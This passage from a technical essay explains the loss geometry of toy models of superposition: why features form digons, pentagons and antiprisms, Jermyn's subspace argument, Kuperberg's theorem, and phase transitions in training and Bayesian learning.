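When several features are active, the ReLU no longer removes all negative interference. Splitting the training loss by the number of active features in the input shows how much this matters.

### The loss sorted by the number of active features

Write p for the density, 1 − S. An input with n features has a particular set of k active features with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the expected loss is

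L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

where L_k adds up the expected losses for every choice of k active features. L₀, the loss on an empty input, is Σᵢ ReLU(bᵢ)², so it only penalises positive biases. The one-sparse loss is

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ (x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² dx + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫ ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)x + bⱼ)² dx

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. As in the linear model, the first sum is feature benefit and the second is interference. With zero bias, the integrals reduce to

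L₁ = ⅓ [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ]

The bracketed expression is the same as in the linear model, except that the ReLU drops every negative inner product. If a fixed number of columns have length 1 and the rest have length 0, the first sum is constant and only the interference depends on the columns' directions. This is why Elhage and colleagues compare the model to the Thomson problem.

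In a model with 400 features, most inputs have several active features unless the density is very low. At a density of 0.01, about 91% of inputs have at least two. But if the columns form orthogonal groups, only features in the same group can interfere with one another. At the same density, both features of a digon are active in just one input in 10,000. Splitting the space this way therefore makes the one-sparse loss a better guide to the total loss.

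### How much loss each shape removes

The following calculation uses the one-sparse loss with zero bias to compare shapes. Suppose N equivalent features occupy d dimensions, and every column has squared length s. For one feature, let P be the sum of its squared cosines with the other features, counting only positive cosines. Leaving out the common factor of ⅓, each feature adds

(1 − s)² + s²P

to the loss. This is lowest at s = 1/(1 + P), where it equals P/(1 + P). A feature that the model ignores adds 1, so storing it removes 1/(1 + P). The loss removed per dimension is therefore

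(N/d) / (1 + P)

| Shape | N/d | P | Best squared length | Loss removed per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 1.33 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Heptagon | 3.5 | 0.777 | 0.56 | 1.97 |
| Digon | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Octahedron | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cube | 2.67 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Icosahedron | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
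| Pentagon | 2.5 | 0.191 | 0.84 | 2.10 |
| Square antiprism (z² = 1/3) | 2.67 | 0.260 | 0.79 | 2.12 |

The value of exactly 2 recurs because every centrally symmetric tight frame gives this value. A shape is centrally symmetric if the opposite of every corner is also a corner. In a tight frame of N unit vectors in d dimensions, each vector's squared inner products with the whole set, itself included, add up to N/d. If the frame is centrally symmetric, the vectors come in opposite pairs, and a given vector's inner products with the two members of a pair have equal squares but opposite signs. The positive inner products therefore account for half the total, N/(2d). This half consists of 1, from the vector's product with itself, and P, from the other vectors. Hence 1 + P = N/(2d), and the loss removed per dimension is 2, the same as for the digon, whatever the frame's size.

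The pentagon and the antiprism do better because they are not centrally symmetric, and more than half of each feature's squared inner products come from negative inner products, which add nothing to the loss here. Turning one face of a cube by 45 degrees to make an antiprism leaves each feature's dimensionality at 3/8 but raises the loss removed from 2 to 2.12, which is a reason for the antiprism to appear instead of the cube. But the antiprism's advantage over the digon is only about 6%, and the pentagon's is about 5%. With margins this small, other terms in the loss can easily keep the digon ahead, which may be why the plateau at 1/2 is so wide.

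The same formula explains the missing line at 3/5. The triangular bipyramid removes 5 units of loss in three dimensions, 3 from the triangle and 2 from the digon. The umbrella, which gives all five features an equal share, removes only about 3.2. Three digons remove 2 units per dimension, but the six axes of an icosahedron remove at most about 1.52, even when the end of each axis is chosen to leave as few positive inner products as possible.

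However, the calculation doesn't rule out large groups. If 200 opposite pairs form a tight frame in 30 dimensions, they also reduce the loss by 2 per dimension. The best squared length is then 0.15, so the model recovers 15% of each of 400 features, whereas 30 digons recover 60 features completely. With zero bias and one active feature per input, the loss is the same for both. Any preference between them must come from the biases or from inputs with several active features.

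### What happens when several features are active

Negative interference adds nothing to the one-sparse loss, but it reduces the output of any other active feature, as in the triangle with two active features.

Positive interference also compounds because the false signals add up before the error is squared. In a pentagon with columns of length 1, one active neighbour at full strength produces a false signal of 0.309 and a squared error of about 0.095. Two active neighbours produce a false signal of 0.618 and a squared error of 0.382, four times as much.

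A feature with fewer partners is less likely to be active at the same time as one of them. At a density of 0.05, the chance that at least one partner is active is 5% for a feature in a digon, 10% in a triangle, 19% in a pentagon and 30% in a square antiprism. In a single block of 60 features, it is about 95%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the toy model may tend to form orthogonal factors for this reason, since many features interfering at once could greatly increase the loss.

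In the two-feature case from the first section, a digon with unit columns and zero bias has a lower loss than a dedicated dimension when the density p is below 4/7. This threshold depends on the bias of the ignored feature. Without that bias, ignoring the feature would give a loss of p/3, and the digon, with a loss of p²/3, would have the lower loss at every density below 1.

A similar calculation compares a pentagon with two digons for five equally important features in a plane. The digons leave one feature out, and their expected loss is

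p/3 + 5p²/12 ≈ 0.333p + 0.417p²

For the pentagon, with zero bias and the squared length of 0.84 from the table, the loss up to second order is about

0.267p + 0.956p²

The pentagon has the smaller first term because it stores all five features. Its second term is more than twice as large as the digons', mainly because five of its ten feature pairs are nearly opposite, while the digons have only two opposite pairs. The curves cross at a density of about 0.12, and the pentagon has the lower loss only below that density. This roughly matches the small experiment described earlier, in which trained models formed two digons at a density of 0.2 and a pentagon at 0.1, although the features there varied in importance.

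### Why triangles and tetrahedra need a different explanation

Triangles and tetrahedra remove less loss per dimension than digons, yet both appear in trained models. Inputs with several active features do not explain this on their own. For three features in a plane, with unit columns and zero bias, the expected losses are

- equilateral triangle: 3p²/8 + p³/8
- digon and a dedicated dimension: p²/3

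The triangle spreads the interference over three pairs, each with a smaller error than a digon's, but the total is larger at every density.

Elhage and colleagues explain simplices by which direction of the input the model drops. Dropping the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), gives a regular simplex, like the triangle seen along the diagonal of a cube. They regard this as a minimal form of superposition and argue that the all-ones direction is the best one to drop when features are equally important and equally sparse. For three features in a plane, dropping (1, 1, 0) instead gives a digon and a dedicated dimension for the third feature.

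Before any rescaling of the columns, a simplex outputs xᵢ − x̄ for feature i, where x̄ is the average of the simplex's features. The model loses only this average, and a bias can add back its expected value. Calculations that set the bias to zero leave out this benefit.

The bias does change the ranking when every feature is active. With a bias of 1/2, the triangle's outputs before the ReLU are xᵢ − x̄ + 1/2, and their total squared error is 1/12. A digon with squared length 1/2 and the same bias, plus a dedicated dimension, also gives 1/12. The digon's outputs never fall below zero, so the ReLU doesn't change them. The triangle's outputs can fall as low as −1/6, and the ReLU raises the negative ones to zero, which brings them closer to the true values and lowers the triangle's loss by about 0.26%.

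That advantage is very small and applies only at a density of 1. It shows that biases can favour a triangle, but not how large the effect is at the densities where triangles form. Triangles have a fraction of 2/3, above the plateau at 1/2, so they should appear mainly in models with denser data, where predicting the average of the features helps.

### What negative biases change in very sparse data

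At the opposite extreme, a negative bias removes weak positive interference, which favours shapes with more features. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss with biases in models with two hidden dimensions, where each input has exactly one active feature.

For two digons forming a square, the optimal bias is 0 and the optimal column length is 1. For the pentagon, these values are −0.282 and 1.170, and for the hexagon, they are −0.618 and 1.321. With six features in total, the loss is 0.06874 for the pentagon, which leaves one feature out, and 0.04819 for the hexagon.

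To compare these results with the zero-bias table, one can convert them to the same units. Minimising the formula from Chen and colleagues for two larger polygons extends the comparison:

| Polygon | Loss removed per dimension, zero bias | Loss removed per dimension, best bias |
|---|---|---|
| Square (two digons) | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 2.10 | 2.38 |
| Hexagon | 2 | 2.57 |
| Heptagon | 1.97 | about 2.62 |
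| Octagon | 2 | about 2.61 |

The gain comes with larger errors on weak signals. In the hexagon, a feature with a value below about 0.35 produces no output, and a value of 0.5 comes out as about 0.25. Training still favours this arrangement because storing more features lowers the loss by more than these errors raise it.

So the pentagon's advantage over the hexagon depends on the bias. *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a blog post by an independent researcher, describes a calculation by Tom Henighan of Anthropic that balances the loss from ignored features against interference between nearest neighbours. The calculation gives five as the best number of features in a plane, which agrees with the zero-bias ranking. But when the researcher trained models with six equally important features, some formed pentagons and others hexagons, depending on the random seed and the optimiser (the algorithm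 that updates the weights).

In the pentagon run that the blogger examined, one feature had a high loss but received only small updates. Replacing just that feature's starting weights with those from a hexagon run produced a hexagon instead. This suggests that training had become stuck, as one would expect if the hexagon has the lower loss.

If only the one-sparse loss with biases mattered, very sparse models should therefore contain hexagons or heptagons, but the 2022 experiment had no lines for these shapes. Two plausible reasons for their absence are that some inputs have several active features and that, in 30 dimensions, the model can form shapes of three or more dimensions instead.

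### Jermyn's argument about many groups or one

In *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, Jermyn (2022) gave a more general argument about how the number of groups should depend on the loss. He considered n features in d dimensions, divided evenly among k orthogonal subspaces, so that each subspace has d/k dimensions and n/k features. He assumed that the loss is a sum over pairs of features, where each pair's contribution depends on the cosine of the angle between them and is zero if they are perpendicular.

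Only pairs in the same subspace interfere, and there are about n²/(2k) of them. If ε is their typical cosine and ℓ(ε) the resulting loss, then

L ≈ n² ℓ(ε) / (2k)

Increasing k reduces the number of interfering pairs but crowds the features within each subspace, which increases ε. To estimate ε, Jermyn used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about fitting many nearly perpendicular vectors into a large space. A simplified form of the lemma says that the typical cosine between M vectors in D dimensions is proportional to √(ln M / D). Each subspace has n/k features and d/k dimensions, so ε is proportional to √(k ln(n/k) / d).

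The outcome depends on how sharply the loss rises with the cosine. Jermyn described this with an exponent α, where ℓ(ε) behaves like ε^α. When α is small, weak and strong interference add nearly the same loss, so the model should minimise the number of interfering pairs by using many small subspaces. When α is large, the strongest interference dominates the loss, so the model should use one large subspace in which every cosine is small.

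In the original post, Jermyn mistakenly wrote that the loss has no stationary point when α is at least 2. Aryan Bhatt pointed out in a comment that the condition should be reversed. Bhatt also noticed that the formula for the best number of subspaces increased with α, which contradicted the post's conclusion. For α above 2, the stationary point given by the simplified formula is a maximum of the loss.

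Jermyn traced the problem to a missing term. The fuller version of the bound is

ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4 ln M / D

and the cubic term makes interference grow faster as a subspace becomes crowded. He could no longer solve the problem with a formula, so he computed the loss numerically for n = 100,000 and d = 10,000. For α up to 2, the best number of subspaces was between the extremes and fell as α rised. Slightly above 2, a single subspace became best. The numerical results therefore supported his original conclusion, although the mathematics behind it had changed.

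He used the expansion of the loss to connect α to sparsity. In very sparse data, negative biases remove weak interference, so the strongest interference matters most and α is effectively large. In dense data, many features interfere at once, so the average matters more and α is effectively small. This fits the change from digons to pentagons and antiprisms as features become sparser. It fits triangles and tetrahedra less well, since they occupy more dimensions than digons but store fewer features per dimension.

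A result about a related network supports the large-α side of the argument. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as t³, removed the bias, and let features be positive or negative. With the cube, the one-sparse loss contains the sixth power of each inner product, so weak interference adds almost nothing to the loss. They prove that in a large space with very sparse inputs, the loss a model can remove grows in proportion to d³. A single group of d³ nearly perpendicular vectors achieves this, up to a constant factor, whereas perpendicular columns remove loss only in proportion to d.

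However, an odd power does not remove negative interference, so a digon has no advantage in this network. The exact optimum is also still unknown, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that training would find an arrangement as structured as the one in their proof.

### Do the packing bounds apply to small groups?

The groups in the 2022 experiment have one to three dimensions, and Jermyn's bound does not reach that far. For cosines up to 1, the left side of the inequality is at most 1/6. The bound therefore requires

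D ≥ 24 ln M

Even for two vectors, this means at least 17 dimensions. For groups with two features per dimension, as in a digon, the smallest group the bound covers has 135 dimensions and 270 features. In Jermyn's numerical example, with ten features per dimension, the smallest has about 180 dimensions, so the 10,000 dimensions can be divided into at most 55 subspaces. His "small" subspaces are therefore much larger than the hidden layer of the 30-dimensional model. Jermyn noted that the bound stops applying well before k reaches d.

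The lemma guarantees that a good arrangement exists when the condition holds, but it does not show that smaller groups are bad. The argument also treats a cosine of −1 as the worst possible interference, although in the ReLU model it is harmless when only one feature is active.

The zero-bias calculation applies to small groups. With zero bias, the loss is the square of the positive inner products, so α is 2, close to the value at which Jermyn's optimum changes from several subspaces to one. This agrees with the result that centrally symmetric tight frames of every size have the same loss. A negative bias makes the loss less sensitive to weak interference, and in the plane it favours larger polygons.

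### Whether orthogonal pairs have to form groups

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked in the comments why perpendicular pairs should divide the features into separate groups, even if the loss rewards such pairs. Jermyn first replied that exact orthogonality implies disjoint subspaces. Nanda countered with a regular octagon, which has many perpendicular pairs but does not split into separate groups. He also suggested that 2n vectors in n dimensions might form two sets of n mutually perpendicular vectors, with one set at an arbitrary angle to the other.

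Jermyn agreed and compared the two strategies by counting perpendicular pairs, with each pair counted in both orders. Dividing n features among k orthogonal subspaces gives n²(1 − 1/k) pairs, and forming n/d overlapping sets of d perpendicular vectors gives about nd. For 60 features in 30 dimensions, 30 digons give 3,480 pairs and two overlapping sets give about 1,800. Jermyn added that some other arrangement might still do better.

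At most d non-zero vectors in d dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another. If the vectors are nodes in a network and each perpendicular pair is linked, the network therefore cannot contain d + 1 mutually linked nodes. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, states that such a network has the most links when its nodes form d groups of nearly equal size, with every node linked to all nodes outside its own group. The vectors in each group must then lie on a single line. Nanda had guessed this arrangement in the same discussion.

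Counting perpendicular pairs therefore predicts only one-dimensional orthogonal groups. With more than two features per dimension, such groups would put at least two features on some line in the same direction, so the model could not distinguish them. Pentagons and antiprisms keep features distinct but have fewer perpendicular pairs.

The signs of the inner products give a better answer to Nanda's question. A model that must avoid all positive interference can represent at most two features per dimension. *Random sequential adsorption of discs on constant-curvature surfaces* (2017) gives a short proof by induction, which takes one vector as the north pole. The others must lie on or below the equator, and at most one can be at the south pole. Projecting the rest onto the equatorial space cannot make any of their inner products positive, so by the induction hypothesis there are at most 2(d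 − 1) of them. Adding the two poles gives a maximum of 2d vectors.

Close to this limit, the features have to split into groups. Alfakih (2019), in *On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations*, gives a simple proof of a theorem by Kuperberg. If N unit vectors span d dimensions, N is between d + 2 and 2d, and no inner product is positive, then the space divides into N − d orthogonal subspaces. Each subspace contains one more vector than it has dimensions. The proof has three steps:

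1. Write the Gram matrix as I − Δ. The entries of Δ are the inner products between different vectors with their signs reversed, so none of them is negative.
2. The Gram matrix has N rows but rank d, so it has N − d independent directions with eigenvalue 0. In these directions Δ has eigenvalue 1, which is its largest, since the Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues.
3. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix with no negative entries whose nodes are all connected has only one independent direction with the largest eigenvalue. Δ has at least two, so it must consist of at least N − d separate blocks.

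The theorem applies in every dimension from 2 upwards, including the small dimensions that Jermyn's bound does not cover. *Low frame coherence via zero-mean tensor embeddings* (2017) notes that bounds by Rankin likewise solve the problem of spreading at most 2d vectors as far apart as possible in d dimensions.

For five features in three dimensions, the theorem requires two orthogonal subspaces, a line with two features and a plane with three. The triangular bipyramid fits this pattern, but the three features in the plane need not form an equilateral triangle. For 60 features in 30 dimensions, the theorem requires 30 digons. For 45 features in 30 dimensions, it requires 15 subspaces but allows different sizes and shapes. Fifteen triangles satisfy the theorem, as do 15 planes that each contain a digon and a dedicated feature.

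Some positive interference is unavoidable with 61 features in 30 dimensions, so the theorem no longer applies. If the model avoids positive interference, the theorem explains why digons, triangles and tetrahedra occupy separate subspaces, but it does not explain why pentagons and square antiprisms do.

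## What the sudden jumps between configurations show

Digons, pentagons and square antiprisms remove similar amounts of loss per dimension, so a small change in the data can change which is best. Elhage and colleagues found that the best configuration changes abruptly as the data changes. They also saw abrupt changes within a single training run, while the data stayed the same. The first kind of change is a difference between networks trained on different data, each at its lowest loss, whereas the second happens inside one network, which may settle in a configuration that isn't the best.

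Elhage and colleagues compare the jumps during training to an electron jumping between energy levels in an atom. This is only an analogy, because the levels in the toy models are values of D_i, such as 1/2 or 2/5, and the quantity that drops is the loss rather than energy.

### From a pentagon to two digons

The best configuration changes most clearly in an experiment with five features in two dimensions. When all five had equal importance and a density of 0.05, they formed a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then changed the density of only one feature.

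Small changes in how often one feature was active only stretched the pentagon. The other features moved away from that feature when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. Once the feature became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two digons and the rare feature's column shrank to zero.

The configuration changes from five features with a dimensionality of 2/5 each to four with 1/2 each. Both sets add up to 2, so the features use all the available capacity before and after the change and only divide it differently.

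The collapse makes sense because storing a fifth feature in the plane crowds the other four just as much however rarely it is active. If it is almost never active, storing it reduces the loss too little to make up for the crowding.

### What makes the change first-order

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely, for any discontinuous change, rather than in the strict sense that physicists reserve for infinitely large systems. They make the more specific claim that the collapse of the pentagon is a first-order change, meaning that two separate configurations exist on both sides of the transition, each with its own smooth loss curve, and the curves cross. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope and the weights both jump.

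In the two-feature model from the first section, for example, the idealised digon and the dedicated dimension have exactly equal losses at a density of 4/7. As density rises past this point, the dedicated dimension becomes better than the digon, and the slope of the lowest loss against density drops from 8/21 to 1/21.

A similar calculation works for the pentagon when the data are so sparse that at most one feature is active at a time. Let the rare feature's density be r times that of the others. With the best biases, a regular pentagon has an average squared error of about 0.0158 whenever one of its features is active. Two digons have no error when one of their four features is active, but an average error of 1/3 when the ignored feature is. Dividing both expected losses by the density of the common features leaves

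- pentagon: 0.0158 × (4 + r)
- two digons: r/3

These lines cross at r ≈ 0.20. Below that value the digons have lower loss, and the slope of the lowest loss changes from 0.33 to 0.016 there. The real pentagon can stretch to suit the rare feature, which lowers its curve and moves the crossing to a smaller r. At a density of 0.05, inputs with several active features also matter, so 0.20 illustrates the mechanism but is not a prediction of where the 2022 models switched.

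Elhage and colleagues confirmed the crossing with trained networks. Gradient descent often got stuck in two dimensions, much more than in three, so they trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. The discarded runs traced the loss curves of the competing geometries, which shows that a network could end training as a pentagon even when two digons would have had lower loss, or the reverse. If one feature slowly became rarer during training, a network that had formed a pentagon would probably keep it for some time after the curves crossed.

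### The run that ended in digons

To look for jumps during training, Elhage and colleagues returned to models with many uniform features. They picked one whose features all ended up in digons and plotted each feature's dimensionality, D_i, throughout training. Some features jumped between values and swapped places. The loss dropped at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second.

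Swapping two uniform features leaves the expected loss unchanged, so a swap alone cannot explain the drop in loss. Something else must have improved too, such as the number of features stored or the angles between them. Showing what improved would require the Gram matrix before and after each jump, as well as the curves of D_i.

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so a jump is only sudden compared with the waiting time before it. The smallest model shows how this can happen. Take one hidden dimension with weights [1, −w], zero biases and very sparse data. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the second has a small weight of the opposite sign. Negative interference is harmless here, so the only remaining loss comes from the second feature:

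L = p(1 − w²)²/3

where p is the density. If the weights follow the gradient continuously, u = w² changes at the rate

du/dt = (8p/3) u(1 − u)

This is the logistic growth equation. While u is small, its growth rate is nearly proportional to u, so a small weight grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at 1. Meanwhile, the second feature's dimensionality, u/(1 + u), rises from about 0 to 1/2.

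| Starting weight w | Time until D₂ reaches 0.05 | Further time until D₂ reaches 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 10.9 | 4.4 |

Time is in units of 3/(8p). A smaller starting weight lengthens the wait before the jump but not the jump itself. About 86% of the fall in the loss happens while D₂ rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore produce a plateau followed by a fast change without any discontinuity in the training process, though the jumps in the digon run may have had a different cause.

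### Six correlated features in three dimensions

Networks with three hidden dimensions are easier to follow because the columns can be plotted as points in space. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used six features in two sets of three. The features in a set were always all active or all zero, but their values when active were independent. Training went through distinct stages, visible in the loss curve, and each stage corresponded to a simple geometric transformation of the six points.

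The network first learned a linear solution like that of principal component analysis and then moved to a better, nonlinear one. For each set, the direction in which all three features increase together has a variance of 5p/6 − 3p²/4, where p is the density of the set. Directions that capture only differences between those features have a variance of p/12. At a density of 0.1, these variances are 0.076 and 0.0083. A linear model favours directions with high variance, so it would start by storing one combined signal for each set, without distinguishing between the features in it.

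The final arrangement was an octahedron in which each digon joined a feature from one set to a feature from the other. This made the three features in each set perpendicular, so they could all be active without interfering. With unit columns and zero biases, the expected loss of this octahedron is p². If two of the three digons instead joined features from the same set, the loss would be 2p/3 + p²/3, because both features in those digons would be active whenever their set was. At a density of p = 0.1, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.07.

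Elhage and colleagues describe this octahedron as a strong attractor, but the network reached it by different routes. Partway through training, some runs went directly to an antiprism, while others first organised the features into antipodal pairs. The researchers presume the route depended on which geometry the network was closest to at that point. Both routes can lead to the octahedron because a regular octahedron is also a triangular antiprism, with two opposite faces as its triangles. If each set forms one of these triangles, every antipodal pair contains one feature from each set.

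They relate the early linear stage to previous findings that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation first, although their data did not quite meet the conditions of the relevant theorem. Unlike the digon run, the octahedron run used correlated features, so its data contained a coarse structure (the two sets) and a finer one (the features within each set). Learning in stages is less surprising for such data than for uniform features.

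### Polygons and their loss levels

Chen and colleagues studied a two-dimensional model in which each input has exactly one active feature. For six features, they could calculate in advance where training might pause.

They looked for critical points, which are weights and biases at which the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Gradient descent slows down near such a point, so the loss curve shows a plateau. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points when the columns have the right length and the biases the right value. The proof also covers models with more features than corners, where the remaining columns are zero. For larger polygons with up to 203 corners, columns of equal length and equal negative biases, they found no solutions except when the number of corners is a multiple of four.

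The polygon with four corners, a pair of perpendicular digons, has several variants, because a feature at one of the corners can have such a negative bias that its output is always zero. Chen and colleagues call such a feature dead. An ignored feature can also have either a negative bias or a positive one of 1/12. The positive bias brings its output closer to its average value, which slightly lowers the loss. Counting these variants, they describe 18 families of critical points for six features. Their formula gives the following losses for half of them:

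| Configuration | Features stored | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dead corners | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Three dead corners | 1 | 0.278 | about 1.0 |
| Two dead corners | 2 | 0.222 | about 1.7 |
| One dead corner | 3 | 0.167 | about 3.0 |
| Two digons | 4 | 0.111 | about 5.3 |
| Two digons, one positive bias | 4 | 0.104 | about 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 5 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
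| Hexagon | 6 | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

In the upper rows, each additional feature lowers the loss by exactly 1/18. The levels here are values of the loss, unlike those in the 2022 analogy, which are values of D_i.

The last column lists the local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely the weights and biases must be set to stay at a given loss. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The model has 12 weights and six biases. Rotating the whole hexagon does not change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the plain pentagon, the ignored feature's short column and negative bias can also vary freely, which removes three more directions and gives a coefficient of 7. The values marked "about" are estimates from sampling, some with large errors.

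### The jumps in training

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 training inputs and started each network near a four-cornered configuration, with a little random noise added. They chose this start because it made the network more likely to visit high-loss configurations, where they could observe transitions. Each run lasted 4,500 passes through the data.

The plateaus in the loss matched the calculated critical points. Nearly every transition increased the number of stored features by one. In some runs, the network went from three stored features to two complete digons. In others, it went from two digons to a pentagon, the reverse of the collapse that Elhage and colleagues produced by making one feature rarer. Another transition, from the plain pentagon to the one with a positive bias, changed only the ignored feature's bias.

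According to the appendix, only seven of 30 random seeds produced these transitions. A second experiment provides broader evidence for the loss levels themselves. Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from a wide range of weights, and plateaus at the calculated losses dominated the results.

Dead features may explain why training can stop early. A feature whose output is always zero produces no gradient through that output, however large its error, so it can't recover directly. In the transitions between four-cornered configurations, the number of dead corners and the number of ignored features with positive biases both fell by one. This would happen if an ignored feature that could still learn replaced a dead one.

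No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon has a lower loss. Calculations by Chen and colleagues help explain why. Any small change to the pentagon's weights and biases either raises the loss or leaves it the same, so the pentagon is a local minimum, as is the pentagon with a positive bias. Noise in training would have to raise the loss before the network could reach a hexagon. Chen and colleagues say this may happen, but with a low probability at each step. The low probability fits the blog experiment in the previous section, where some networks with six features remained pentagons.

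### Comparing training with Bayesian learning

Chen and colleagues also asked which configurations a Bayesian learner would prefer. Such a learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities to fit the data, rather than following a path through the weights. The updated probabilities form the posterior distribution.

With few training inputs, the posterior favours configurations that many settings of the weights can produce, even if their loss is fairly high. With more inputs, a low loss matters more. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, expresses this trade-off as an approximate score for each configuration:

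nL + λ log n + c

Here n is the number of training inputs (elsewhere, the number of features), L is the loss, λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is treated as a constant. The configuration with the lowest score is the most probable.

Going from a pentagon to a hexagon lowers L by 0.02055, but raises λ by 1.5 and c by about 2.75. At 300 inputs, the benefit from the lower loss is about 6.2 and the penalty from the higher λ and c is about 11.3, so the pentagon is favored. At 1,000 inputs, the benefit is 20.6 and the penalty is 13.1, so the hexagon is favored. The two scores are equal at 601 inputs. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n, the hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 inputs.

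This agreement is good evidence for the theory in this small model, but it covers a limited range of sample sizes. Below about 400 inputs, the samples were often far from any known critical point and hard to classify. At 4,000 inputs, the sampling method got stuck. Most of its chains began in the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left it, and only one of those reached the hexagon.

The Bayesian transition resembles the collapse of the pentagon in the 2022 experiment more than it does a jump during training. In both, two smooth curves cross as the experimenter changes a setting, the number of inputs in the Bayesian case and the density of a feature in the 2022 experiment. Neither crossing guarantees that a network in training will move from one configuration to the other. For example, the change from pentagon to hexagon occurs in the posterior but not in the training runs.

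Chen and colleagues propose a connection in the opposite direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It states that whenever training moves from one configuration to another, the posterior also has a transition between the same two as the number of inputs grows. This mainly requires the learning coefficient to increase when the loss falls, and their estimates met this requirement for every transition they observed. When they included the constant terms, the evidence still favoured a Bayesian counterpart for all but two transitions, where it was inconclusive. Both were between configurations with several dead corners, where the predicted transition occurs at so few inputs that the approximation is unreliable.

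The hypothesis is therefore consistent with the handful of transitions tested so far, all in one model. If it is right, it limits which jumps can happen in training but doesn't predict when they will happen or which of them a given network will make.

### Whether the shapes last once they form

A plateau appears in D_i only if a configuration lasts for many training steps. Ivanov and colleagues prove that saturated weights form perpendicular tight frames, but the proof applies to one set of weights at a time. To address how configurations last, they connect their tight-frame results to gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their overview presents saturated tight frames as stable fixed points of training, although they later describe stability under gradient descent as a hypothesis.

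Part of the explanation follows from symmetry. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the gradient in this model acts only through the Gram matrix. As a result, each column moves along a weighted sum of all the columns. Suppose three uniform features with equal biases form an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, the gradient gives the first column some weight α and each of the other two the same weight β, so W₁ moves along

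αW₁ + β(W₂ + W₃)

The three columns add up to zero, so W₂ + W₃ = −W₁ and the expression becomes (α − β)W₁. This means W₁ can change length but not direction. Adding a digon in a perpendicular direction doesn't affect the triangle's movement, because the digon's two columns receive equal weights and add up to zero. A triangular bipyramid therefore keeps its shape under gradient flow, although the triangle's columns and the digon's columns may change length at different rates.

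However, this argument applies only to a shape that is already perfectly symmetric, and it doesn't show whether a small distortion would shrink or grow. A pencil balanced exactly on its point stays upright until something touches it. Real training uses random samples of data, which constantly disturb the symmetry.

Saturation alone does not make a configuration stable. The weights [1, 0] saturate a single dimension, but the logistic equation above shows that with zero biases and sparse data, a slightly negative second weight grows until the two features form a digon. The dimensionalities sum to exactly 1 throughout, so monitoring only the sum would miss the jump.

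Whether a configuration is stable depends on the shape of the loss around it. Chen and colleagues calculated how the loss curves in every direction around pentagons and hexagons in their two-dimensional model, and showed that both are stable. Their result covers inputs with one active feature, and it does not settle whether a tetrahedron or a square antiprism is stable in 30 dimensions, where the features around it can also move.

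### Could smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps?

The digon run led Elhage and colleagues to suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many small jumps. They cite related cases of sudden change in networks. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that language models develop induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, during a short period of training. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum found abrupt changes in networks learning modular arithmetic. Another case is grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

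The arithmetic of the toy model makes the idea plausible. Suppose a model with 400 very sparse features has stored 59 of them and adds one more to complete its thirtieth digon. Almost all its loss comes from the features it has not stored, and their number falls from 341 to 340, so the loss drops by about 0.3%. In a model ten times as large, storing one more feature would lower the loss by about 0.03%, which is too small to see on most plots.

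Small jumps produce a smooth curve only if they happen at different times. In the logistic example, the time needed for a jump is inversely proportional to the feature's density, so a feature ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Features in natural data differ greatly in frequency, which would spread their jumps over a long period. Uniform features all have the same frequency. Differences in their starting weights could still spread out their jumps, but the effect is weaker, because a starting weight ten times smaller delays a jump by only about as long as the jump takes.

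None of these observations shows that a smooth loss curve consists of jumps. Elhage and colleagues chose the digon run as a single illustration, and its loss curve had visible drops. They chose the octahedron run because it was striking, and left a detailed study of training for later work. Chen and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that plateaus correspond to particular geometries, but their networks had only six features and their main experiment started from weights chosen to make transitions easier to see. The changes in language models and modular arithmetic were noticeable because they were large.

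A smooth curve could also come from thousands of features improving gradually at the same time, with no jumps. The total loss would look the same in both cases.

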